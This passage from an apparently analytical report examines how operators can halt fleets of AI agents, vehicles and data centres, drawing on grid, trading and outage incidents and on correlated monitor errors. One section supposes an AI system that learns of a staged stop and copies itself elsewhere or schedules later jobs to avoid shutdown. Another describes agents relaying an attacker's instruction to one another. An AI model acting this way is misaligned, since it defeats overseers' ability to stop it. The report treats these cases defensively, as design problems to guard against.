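The effect depends on who gets B's 48 places. If B treats all 100 requests alike, its own customers lose more than half of their service although nothing is wrong with B. If 5 of A's 60 requests come from hospitals, this equal treatment means B serves two or three of those five on average. If B puts the hospital requests first, it can serve all five from its spare capacity and have three places left. Programs also tend to retry when a request fails. If the 52 unserved requests come back along with the next 100, B can serve fewer than a third of the 152.

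To absorb all of A's customers, B would need 150% spare capacity, which nobody is likely to pay for. Moving some requests to a smaller model is cheaper. If B has one that needs a third of the computing power, it can serve all 100 requests by using the full model for 22 and the small one for 78. This depends on the small model being good enough for those 78, and on B's customers accepting worse service so that B can also serve a competitor's customers.

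B has little reason to arrange this during an emergency and may not know which new requests come from a hospital, so the priorities have to be set beforehand. A hospital could pay B to reserve places for it. But reserved places cost money even when nobody uses them, so a system based only on contracts will favour customers who can pay over those who most need the service. For critical infrastructure, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, could coordinate the switch to fallbacks.

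Even a fallback with enough capacity can fail if nobody has practised using it. The password for the backup account may have expired, or the backup model may misinterpret instructions that engineers wrote for the usual one. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, calls for incident response to include degraded or manual operation. That requires operators who can run the plant without the AI at any hour when it might stop, with only the staff on shift at the time.

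### Character.AI's step-down for minors

Companies can also use steps to soften a permanent withdrawal. Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, and several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children. In October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day at first and lower the limit as the date approached. It planned to let them keep making videos, stories and streams with the characters.

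In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a spokesperson said the slow roll-out was deliberate and that the company had consulted experts in online safety for teenagers. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, still feared that some young users might harm themselves when the ban took effect, and asked the state to issue a public warning. KQED recalled a 14-year-old who had become despondent after his mother took away his phone and with it his chatbot. After his death, she saw his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

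eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that open-ended chat ended for minors on 25 November. There is no good evidence on whether tapering spared anyone distress, because the company applied it to all the minors it could identify and left no comparison group. Do and colleagues' finding that loneliness rose less when companies helped users through a change gives some support to the approach.

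Tapering also gave minors almost four more weeks with a feature the company had decided they shouldn't have. A daily limit helps if the danger comes from spending many hours with a character, but much less if one bad conversation can do serious harm. The company could also apply the limit and the ban only to users it recognised as minors, so a teenager whom the system took for an adult would have had neither. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

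### Delay on the lower steps

Reducing service in steps gives people a reason to put off a hard decision. An operator can slow the fleet, wait, suspend some accounts and wait again, while the harm continues. Because suspending a model is costly for the company, managers will be tempted to try one more mild measure. *SoK* warns that late or badly coordinated action in critical infrastructure can let failures spread from one system to the next.

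Companies have sometimes withdrawn AI systems quickly. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that few people depended on either, and they worry that companies will hesitate more once their models are part of many other products.

Perez's study of reported AI incidents offers some evidence that people fail to use the switches they have. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of 1,213 incidents, although a stop was available in 340 of those 972. The database collects cases that went wrong, so it will miss many quick and successful stops. The data also can't show whether milder options caused any of the delays.

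Reducing service in steps is meant to make it easier to act at all. A manager who would wait until morning to shut down a whole service might slow it at 2 a.m. on weak evidence. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown.

Whether to try a mild step first depends on how fast the harm is growing and how soon the operator will know if the step has worked. Let *S* be the stop harm from suspending the model, *h* the continuing harm per hour, *t* the hours needed to see whether the mild step works, and *p* the chance that it does. Assume that the mild step does no harm itself and, if it works, ends the danger at once. Suspending the model immediately costs *S*. Trying the mild step first costs, on average, (1 − *p*)(*ht* + *S*), which is lower when

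*p*/(1 − *p*) > *ht*/*S*.

Suppose suspension would do £30,000 of harm and it takes an hour to test whether a milder step works. If the fault costs £10,000 an hour, the milder step is worth trying when its chance of working is above 25%. If the fault costs £1 million an hour, the chance has to be above 97%, so the operator should almost always go straight to suspension. If monitoring can show within three minutes whether the step has worked, the required chance for the £1 million fault falls to about 63%. Faster monitoring therefore makes mild measures reasonable in more serious incidents.

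Operators won't have exact figures during an incident, so they need to set the rules for skipping steps beforehand. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' published frameworks lack a consistent approach to escalation and clear thresholds for a loss of control. An operator can at least write down the evidence that justifies immediate suspension, such as agents using passwords they were never issued, or harm that continues after staff have removed the capability that seemed to cause it. In the hijacking incident that O'Brien and colleagues imagine, the team leader on duty shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, because the problem is large and nobody knows the cause.

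Each mild step should also have a time limit, after which the operator moves to the next step unless a named person records a reason to wait. This time is useful if staff use it to prepare. While the hospital agents run at half speed, the company can phone duty managers, send them lists of unfilled shifts and ask them to call in reserve nurses. If it then has to suspend the model, fewer wards will be unprepared.

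## Deciding between an instant and a staged stop

An operator that decides to halt the whole fleet must also decide how quickly to do it. An instant stop halts all members as close to simultaneously as the machinery allows. A staged stop halts them in a planned sequence, by place, task, customer or time. The choice depends mainly on whether a member does more harm per minute while running or while halted and waiting for help.

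### A model of stranded vehicles

The numbers in this model are invented. A fleet has *N* = 600 vehicles. Each one that halts blocks part of a road until a crew clears it. Together, the crews clear *m* = 10 a minute, in the order the vehicles halted. The operator spreads the stops evenly over *T* minutes.

As long as *T* is no more than *N*/*m*, which is 60 minutes here, the crews are always busy and finish after an hour. The average vehicle is off the road after 30 minutes. It spends the first *T*/2 of those minutes running and the rest stranded, so for the whole fleet

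running vehicle-minutes = *NT*/2

stranded vehicle-minutes = *N*(*N*/*m* − *T*)/2.

| Stops spread over | Stranded vehicle-minutes | Running vehicle-minutes | Most vehicles stranded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 18,000 | 0 | 600 |
| 30 minutes | 9,000 | 9,000 | 300 |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 18,000 | 0 |

For any stop lasting up to an hour, running and stranded minutes add up to 18,000, so staging only turns stranded minutes into running ones. The operator should stop every vehicle at once if a running minute is worse than a stranded one, and pace the stops to the crews over the full hour if a stranded minute is worse. In this model, stopping over 30 minutes is never better than both extremes. Taking longer than an hour only adds running time, because at the one-hour pace the crews already clear each vehicle as soon as it halts.

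Suppose the fault causes one injury in every 100,000 minutes of driving. Pacing the stops over an hour would cause an average of 0.18 injuries per shutdown. Stopping at once would avoid those injuries but block roads for 300 vehicle-hours. An operator might accept the blocked roads on a quiet Sunday, but not if they include the route to the main hospital.

*N* counts only the vehicles that need a crew. If only 24 of the 600 vehicles can't park themselves legally, the crews finish in under three minutes and staging gains almost nothing. Improving the safe state can therefore make the speed of the stop much less important.

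### When jams grow faster than the number stranded

In the simple model, 600 stranded vehicles do twice as much harm per minute as 300. In practice they probably do more, because queues back up through junctions and block other routes. If the harm per minute grows with the square of the number stranded, spreading the stops over 30 minutes cuts the harm from stranding by three-quarters instead of half.

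A middle pace can be best when each stranded vehicle does more harm as more vehicles are stranded. Suppose a fleet has 600 vehicles, crews clear 10 stranded vehicles a minute, and each running vehicle does 1 unit of harm a minute. Suppose also that each stranded vehicle does 0.5 units a minute when 100 are stranded, 1 unit when 200 are, and 3 units when 600 are. An instant stop then does 36,000 units of harm in total. Spreading the stops evenly over 30 or 60 minutes does 18,000, and spreading them over 45 minutes does 15,750, the lowest total for any even pace.

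The operator can do slightly better by stopping 100 vehicles at once and then one more each time a crew clears one, which causes about 15,200 units of harm. This rule is also easier to use because the stops slow down if the crews do, so nobody has to know the crews' speed in advance. But it needs a deadline, or the rest of the fleet will keep running if the crews can't work at all.

Jams can also slow the crews. If 600 halted vehicles trap the tow trucks and halve the clearing rate to 5 a minute, an instant stop causes 36,000 stranded vehicle-minutes instead of 18,000. An instant stop is then worthwhile only if a minute of running is more than twice as bad as a minute of being stranded.

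### When the fault is uncertain

An operator often has to choose before it knows whether the alarm is real. In the earlier simple model, suppose staff need ten minutes to check. If the fault is real, each minute a vehicle keeps running is three times as bad as a minute it spends stranded. If the alarm is false, running does no harm. The figures below are in stranded vehicle-minutes, and the last column assumes a 20% chance that the fault is real.

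| Plan | Harm if the fault is real | Harm if the alarm is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every vehicle at once | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Check first, then stop every vehicle at once if the fault is real | 36,000 | 0 | 7,200 |
| Stop 10 a minute while checking, then stop the rest at once if the fault is real | 29,000 | 0 | 5,800 |

The third plan does best, although it needlessly interrupts about 100 trips if the alarm is false. Stopping at once beats it only when the chance of a real fault is above 62%. If a minute of running with the fault were 100 times as bad as a minute of being stranded, that threshold would fall to about 3%, so an operator facing a possible catastrophe shouldn't wait for proof that the fault is real.

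The threshold also depends on whether the operator can reverse a stop. The table assumes that a halted vehicle stays put until a crew arrives. If staff could release the vehicles remotely as soon as they found the alarm to be false, the threshold would drop, and stopping at once would be the better plan whenever the chance of a real fault was above one in three.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

On an electricity grid, the members of a fleet affect each other even when nobody has to clear them away. The European grid runs at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. Its frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use and falls when they supply less.

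Under rules introduced in 2005 and 2006, German generators on the low-voltage network had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, says solar power was negligible at the time. The rule makes sense for a single roof, because a frequency that high means the grid has too much power, and switching off stops the panels from adding more.

Solar power then grew. *Grid-related ancillary services*, published by the German economics ministry (BMWi), reports that by 2011 about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar power could have switched off at once on a sunny day, while the reserves of the whole European grid could make up for no more than 3 GW. A small surplus of power could have turned into a large shortage within moments, and possibly a blackout. The estimate came from a study of unfavourable conditions rather than an actual blackout.

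The Bundesregierung's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012) required network companies to adjust each system's inverter, which converts the panels' output for the grid. Where possible, they had to make the inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose. If it couldn't do that without being replaced, they could give it a fixed cut-off between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz, with capacity spread evenly across the 16 possible values. If all 9 GW had been in this group, each cut-off would have removed about 0.56 GW, which the reserves could easily cover. An inverter that switched off also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, so that it wouldn't keep switching on and off.

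The refit was slower and more expensive than choosing varied settings at the start would have been. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) put the cost for solar systems at €65 million to €175 million, excluding management costs. Two years after the ordinance, pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) described delays caused by the number of companies and owners involved. The ministry also found the opposite problem in about 27 GW of wind, biomass and other capacity, which would have switched off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid was already short of power.

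A designer of an AI fleet can make the same mistake by setting a single default value. If every car stops 30 seconds after losing contact with its control centre, a network failure will stop them all at once, as appears to have happened in Wuhan. If the cars can drive safely without the link, the designer can vary the limit by location, so that a car on an elevated road has time to reach an exit. As with the inverters, each car can apply its own limit without receiving a command, which helps when the command channel has failed.

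### The data centres that left the Virginia grid

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage line there. Automatic equipment tried several times to switch the line back on, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting no more than 66 milliseconds. Around the same time, demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts (MW).

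The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that the data centres had switched themselves to backup power and that no power company had disconnected any of this demand. Many data centres had a control that counted voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, moved the building to its own supply until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the lost demand was spread over about 60 connection points, none of which lost more than 85 MW, so an engineer inspecting any one of them would have had little reason to worry about the grid.

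The grid coped on that occasion, with a small rise in frequency and a larger one in voltage. A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. Then on 22 July 2026, a single line failure led to a net drop of about 3,800 MW, the largest recorded by PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states. Almost 3,000 MW of load disconnected first, which pushed the voltage up, and the high voltage caused roughly another 1,100 MW to disconnect. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability, but the second wave shows how a large simultaneous halt can trigger further halts that nobody ordered.

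Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies had copied the same designs from site to site, and nobody had coordinated the thousands of nearly identical devices with each other or with the grid. He doesn't think any individual setting was wrong. His employer will have to comply with new rules, yet he wants the industry to fix the coordination problem.

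Regulators have moved quickly since then, although many of the rules are unfinished. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which recommended seven actions but did not require them. Among other things, it recommended that grid planners find out how fast each data centre can reduce and increase its demand, and study how much demand could disappear at once. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that this is urgent because the drops happen within seconds, which leaves operators almost no time to respond.

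In July 2026, the US energy regulator, FERC, told NERC to file the first mandatory standards for computational loads by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The October draft covered sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage connections (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM does not expect NERC's minimum requirements for ride-through, which means staying connected through a brief disturbance, until 2027.

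Texas has had a ride-through rule since August 2026, but it exempts many sites that had approval or a signed agreement by November 2025. PJM's plan in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) would require data centres to return to at least 90% of their earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. In early 2027, PJM intends to develop limits on how fast demand may change. Those limits matter more for a deliberate shutdown than ride-through rules do, because ride-through rules deal with sites that disconnect by accident.

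### Cutting power to AI data centres

Cutting power to many AI data centres at once would cause the kind of sudden drop in demand that these rules are meant to prevent. ERCOT, Texas's grid operator, states in *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) that the grid's frequency can withstand a sudden loss of up to 3,200 MW of demand. Each of four groups of large sites could exceed that limit if it grew to its full approved size and a single disturbance disconnected the whole group. In June 2026, all four were still below the limit.

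Disconnecting data centres from the grid could destabilize it without stopping the models, because data centres have backup power. Stopping the models through software still reduces demand, because an idle chip uses much less power than a busy one. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that swings in AI power use can "cause physical damage" to grid infrastructure, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

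A 2025 Texas law allows data centres to be cut off from the grid in an emergency. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* calls this power a "kill switch", but legislators created it to protect the grid, not to stop a dangerous AI. According to Utility Dive, it applies to new sites of 75 MW or more, which must install shutoff equipment before they connect.

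A Texas order of July 2026 indicates how fast officials think an AI data centre can stop. It concerns a planned 260 MW site that would share a grid connection with a wind farm. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the site must be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, and the grid operator must give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. Spread evenly over the 30 minutes, the reduction would be less than 9 MW a minute. The developer objected that 30-minute shutdowns cause hardware failures and may lose data. The state's utility commission replied that the company had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection.

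Suppose the authorities wanted to halt 6,000 MW of AI computing in Texas. Stopping it all at once would remove almost twice as much load as the grid can withstand losing. Stopping it in six blocks of 1,000 MW, ten minutes apart, would take 50 minutes and keep each drop well below the limit. The ten-minute interval is a guess based on PJM's nine-minute recovery. PJM runs a larger grid, so Texas's operator would have to set the real interval.

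If 50 minutes is too long, the authorities can cut a site's network links before they reduce the power. This stops the site's models from reaching customers, accounts and other computers, while the servers keep drawing power as the grid operator prepares for the drop in demand. It only works if staff have found every link.

### How an expected halt can cause a rush

A staged stop gives people time to react, and their reactions can make things worse. Many stock exchanges have long faced this problem with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. The pause is meant to give investors time to think, but an investor who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it begins, and those sales push prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

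China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it fell by 7%, trading ended for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. On both days, it reached the 7% threshold within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule after four days of trading.

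Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall the rule caused, but the rush to sell after each pause is what one would expect if investors feared being locked in. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably made the rush worse. American exchanges halt trading at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the American market reached the first threshold on four days and never reached the second, although the two markets differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

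The customers of an AI fleet could behave similarly. Suppose the hospital scheduling company announces at noon that it will halt its agents at six because they sometimes ignore nurses' rest limits. A sensible manager would ask the agents to fill the next two weeks of shifts before then. If every hospital did this, the faulty agents would do two weeks of work in an afternoon, and more nurses would have unsafe hours than if the company had said nothing.

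The company would do better to limit each hospital to its normal amount of work first and then announce the stop. Keeping the stop secret until six would leave the hospitals no time to call in staff. If the company uses automatic thresholds, it should also leave a wide gap between the one that slows the fleet and the one that halts it, so that slowing doesn't lead everyone to expect a shutdown within minutes.

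### When to stop everything at once

Staging is a poor response to harm that spreads from one agent to another. Suppose agents pass on an attacker's instruction in their messages. Ten of 10,000 agents have it, and the number doubles every minute, so nearly all will have it after ten minutes. An operator that halts 500 agents a minute needs 20 minutes to stop them all, and by the halfway point most of the agents still running will be carrying out the instruction. But if the operator can block messages between agents immediately, it may still have time to stop the agents in stages.

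If a staged stop shuts down half of the fleet first, a human intruder who controls the other half knows that someone has noticed and can use the remaining time to copy data, delete logs or create new accounts. For this reason, security teams often close all of an intruder's known ways in at the same time. Waiting another hour to find them all can be better than closing them one at a time, provided the intruder isn't doing serious damage in the meantime.

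The same applies to an AI system that might act against its operator. In a staged stop, the members still running learn that they will be stopped too, either directly or because other members stop replying. A system that tries to avoid shutdown could use the remaining time to copy itself elsewhere or schedule jobs to start later. Agents with an ordinary bug won't do this, so the risk is a reason for an instant stop only when the operator has evidence of such behaviour, or when the system is capable enough that even a small chance of it would be unacceptable.

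Instant stops are also simpler. A staged stop needs a working command channel, a reliable list of the fleet's members, and people willing to carry on until the last member has halted. If the channel is failing, an operator that stops 10 vehicles a minute may lose contact with the last few hundred before it can stop them.

For vehicles, the operator can sometimes take control away from the AI instantly and still halt the vehicles in stages. If each car has a simple second controller that doesn't share the main software, the stop command can transfer control to it within a second. The second controller then drives the car slowly to an assigned space, and the cars park at a pace the streets can handle. This keeps an intruder or a misbehaving model away from the steering without stranding 600 cars. It works only if the intruder can't reach the second controller and that controller can drive in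 traffic, which is hard for a simple program. Without a second controller, the operator has to choose between causing a traffic jam and leaving the vehicles under the control of a system it doesn't trust.

### Choosing a speed by threat and deployment

The table below applies these arguments to common cases. An operator that doesn't yet know whether it faces a bug or an intruder can remove the permissions an intruder would find most useful, such as making payments or contacting outsiders, while it carries out the rest of the stop in stages. Except in the last row, "at once" still allows the short grace periods that let trusted agents finish a step that can't safely be left half done.

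| Threat | Vehicles and robots | Software agents | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault, and running does less harm than a halt | Stop them as fast as crews can clear them | Refuse new tasks, then stop customers with working fallbacks first | Leave the power on and stop the models in stages |
| Known fault, and running does more harm than a halt | Stop them all at once | Stop them all at once | Stop the models as fast as the grid allows, and leave the power on |
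| Unconfirmed alarm | Pace the stops while staff check; stop at once if the possible harm is catastrophic | Hold back irreversible actions while staff check; stop at once if the possible harm is catastrophic | Leave the power on while staff check; cut network links if the possible harm is catastrophic |
| Harm that spreads between copies | Cut the links between them at once, then stop affected ones first | Block messages between them at once; if that fails, stop them all | Cut network links at once, then stop the models in stages |
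| Intruder, or a system that could exploit a warning | Hand control to a separate controller at once and park in stages; without one, stop at once | Revoke access and end every process at once, without warning | Cut network links at once, then reduce power at the grid operator's pace |

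## Building a stop command that works when needed and not otherwise

A stop command can fail to halt the fleet in an emergency, or halt it when nothing is wrong. Making the command easier to trigger reduces missed stops but causes more false ones. Suppose a fleet of payment agents halts automatically once 5% of transactions fail. It may run for hours with a fault that makes 3% of them fail. Lowering the limit to 2% would catch that fault, but then temporary problems at one large bank could halt every customer's agents.

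Refineries and chemical plants face the same choice with their automatic shutdown systems. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide to these systems, calls a missed stop a dangerous failure and a false stop a safe failure. "Safe" is fair for a plant that loses only a day's production, but a halted fleet can block an ambulance, so a fleet designer has to reduce both errors.

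### Voting between triggers

A trigger is anything that can set off the stop, such as a sensor, a monitoring program or a human operator. Engineers often install several and require a certain number to agree. Suppose each trigger has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of firing falsely, and that the triggers err independently.

If triggers err independently, each with a 0.01 probability of missing an emergency and a 0.01 probability of raising a false alarm, then a fleet that either of two triggers can halt misses an emergency only when both miss it, with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. But a false alarm from either one halts the fleet, with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Requiring both triggers to agree swaps these two probabilities. With three triggers and two votes needed, each kind of error requires at least two triggers to err, with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³,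 or about 0.0003.

| Arrangement | Misses a real emergency | Stops the fleet falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Any one of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Requiring two of three triggers to agree is more than 30 times better than a single trigger on both errors, failing to stop when needed and stopping when not needed. It is also the most complex and expensive arrangement, and Kenexis advises using a single device wherever one is good enough.

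The two 0.0003s in the last row apply to different numbers of days, because the system can miss a stop only during an emergency but can stop falsely on any ordinary day. Suppose a real emergency comes once in ten years and each trigger has a 0.01 chance of a false alarm on any given day. Any-one-of-two would halt the fleet for no reason about seven times a year, and two-of-three about once in nine years. Compared with two-of-three, any-one-of-two would prevent about one missed emergency every 50,000 years, so it is the better choice only if a missed emergency is at least about 360,000 times as bad as a false stop.

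### Why triggers fail together

These figures are too optimistic, because triggers often fail for the same reason. Safety engineers account for this with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with similar components. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It proposed β values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The rates varied a great deal between installations, so these values are rough.

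The proposed value for gas detectors was 15%. If 15% of the errors in the example are shared, any-one-of-two misses 0.0015 + 0.0085² ≈ 0.0016 of emergencies, 16 times as many as before. Two-of-three misses about 0.0017, nearly six times as many as before. Adding more triggers of the same kind can't bring either figure below 0.0015. exida, a firm that specialises in such systems, points out that shared causes increase whichever error the arrangement was meant to reduce.

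Three copies of one monitoring program share nearly all of their programming errors, so counting their votes adds almost nothing. Writing the program three times separately helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. In a million test cases per version, 23 versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, but versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. On some inputs, eight failed at once. The students had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem hard.

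According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting again with many versions of a program because AI has made them cheap to produce. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well contain the same mistakes.

The same problem affects AI models used as monitors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Spotting an emergency is a different task, but if the same correlation held for two monitors that each miss 1% of emergencies, both would miss 0.01² + 0.56 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0056 of them. The second monitor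 would then catch fewer than half of the emergencies the first missed, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

It isn't clear that buying monitors from different companies solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share substantially more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference of this kind among leading models. In their tests, adding five weaker open models to six leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence on one set of questions and raised it by more than half on another. But the mixed group's majority votes were more accurate than those of the three leading models only on the second set, so a designer shouldn't choose monitors for their independence alone.

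Triggers that monitor different things are probably better. For the payment fleet, these could be a simple count of refunds at the bank, an AI model that reads the agents' messages, and a person who handles complaints. A bug in the agents' logging software could mislead the AI model but wouldn't change the bank's count.

Voting also covers only the decision to stop. If the order then goes through one server that is down 1% of the time, the fleet will miss about 1% of stops, even if the triggers are perfect.

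### Two failures in stopping and repairing software

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 that began when its engineers used a kill switch. According to Cloudflare (2025), the engineers were enlarging the memory that its firewall uses to inspect requests, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in a popular web-building tool. They made this change gradually, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off using a different system that reaches every server within seconds.

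Turning off the tool meant disabling its firewall rules, and Cloudflare had a kill switch for doing this quickly. Staff had used it successfully before and followed the written procedure. But nobody had ever applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced and crashed because there were none. This bug had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves returned errors for about 25 minutes.

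A fleet of AI agents could easily have the same weakness. A stop command that works on agents that answer questions might crash a program that is waiting for a sub-agent's result. The operator therefore has to try the command on every kind of unit and task in the fleet, including the rare ones.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identified instant worldwide changes as the common factor in this outage and a longer one in November, and called such speed useful but rarely necessary. By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes in steps and automatically reversing them if something went wrong. This remedy is awkward for a stop command, because a gradual release limits the damage from a faulty stop but also delays a necessary one.

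An operator could send the order to 1% of the units, check that they have halted properly and that nothing else has broken, and then send it to the rest. The pause between the two steps must be long enough for monitoring to detect a problem. Cloudflare's alerts went off about three minutes after the change, so a ten-second pause would have been too short. If a threat could exploit the warning given by the first units halting, the operator would have to skip the pause and accept the risk of a bug.

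Kill switches are still worth having despite these failures. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post by a reliability engineer, argues that systems will always behave in unexpected ways, and that staff cope better when they have more ways to change a running system. That seems right, and Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show what can happen when staff have no procedure for stopping a system.

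Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician installed new trading code on seven of Knight's eight servers in late July 2012 and missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system used the same on-off setting that had once activated the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, the old code sent orders repeatedly because it no longer counted the ones that had gone through. Knight made about four million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million.

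While the orders were still going out, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This left the old code active on all eight and made the problem worse. Staff wanted to return to a known state, but the earlier version was safe only as long as nobody used that setting. Any rollback carries this risk, so an operator needs to know that the older version can handle today's inputs.

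Knight could have disconnected its trading system from the market without diagnosing the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it misbehaved and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders going in with the orders coming out, which would have been an excellent trigger for disconnecting the system. Its main risk-monitoring tool raised no automatic alarm, and staff did not act on 97 automated emails, sent before the market opened, that mentioned the old code.

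### Commands and renewed permissions

A designer can make units stop when they receive an order or when they stop receiving a regular signal. In the first design, each unit runs until it receives an order to halt, so if the network fails, the order may not get through and the unit keeps running. In the second, called a heartbeat, a control service regularly sends each unit a signal that renews its permission to run, and the unit halts when that permission expires. A dangerous unit then can't run for long after losing its connection, but a network fault can halt the whole fleet, as appears to have happened to Baidu's taxis in Wuhan.

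The expiry time determines how serious each problem is. If permissions last five minutes, a unit that loses contact can do harm for no more than five minutes, but any network outage longer than that halts every unit it affects. If they last a day, few outages halt any units, but a dangerous unit that loses contact may run for up to a day.

The service that renews permissions can also fail. Amazon's cloud business manages its physical servers through leases, which a program renews by checking each server every few minutes, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains. The checks depended on a database. When the database became unreachable in October 2025, leases began to expire and customers could not start new virtual servers. They still could not start them when the database came back, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB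 Service Disruption* reports that the database errors ended in less than three hours, but the whole event lasted more than 14.

Intoxalock, an American company, makes devices that stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Some drivers have to get the device recalibrated every 25 to 30 days. The company paused some of its systems after a cyberattack on 14 March 2026 and could not complete calibrations, so some customers who were due for one could not start their cars, according to CT Mirror (2026). Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) reported that thousands were unable to drive.

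The long interval probably prevented a much larger stoppage. If due dates are spread evenly over 30 days, each day of an outage immobilises only about 3% of the cars. A fleet designer can deliberately produce the same effect by giving units different expiry times, much as Germany spread out the cut-off frequencies of its solar inverters. Suppose 10,000 agents lose contact with the control service for 45 minutes. If every permission lasts 40 minutes, all 10,000 halt. If the permissions last anywhere from 10 to 70 minutes, spread evenly, about 5,800 halt and the rest keep working. The average is 40 minutes in both cases, so if a real emergency occurs during the outage, the agents do the same total amount of work before they halt. The drawback is that a few agents run for 70 minutes, so the operator should give the longest permissions to the agents that can do the least damage.

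Using both methods makes sense. In an emergency, the operator sends a stop order and stops renewing permissions. If the order reaches 99% of 10,000 units, the remaining 100 halt when their permissions expire, except any that somebody has altered or whose timers have failed.

Adding a second control service that can renew permissions protects against false stops, because the fleet keeps running if either service works. But the operator must then shut off both services to stop the fleet by withholding permission, which makes missed stops more likely, as in both-of-two voting. An intruder who controls either service could also keep the fleet running.

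### What a unit should do when it loses contact

A unit that loses contact can't distinguish between a broken mast, an attack and a deliberate shutdown. In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsche cars in Russia became undrivable. The Moscow Times (2025) reported sudden engine shutdowns and blocked fuel delivery. Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said that cars had lost connection to their satellite-linked alarm modules and that any model could lock itself.

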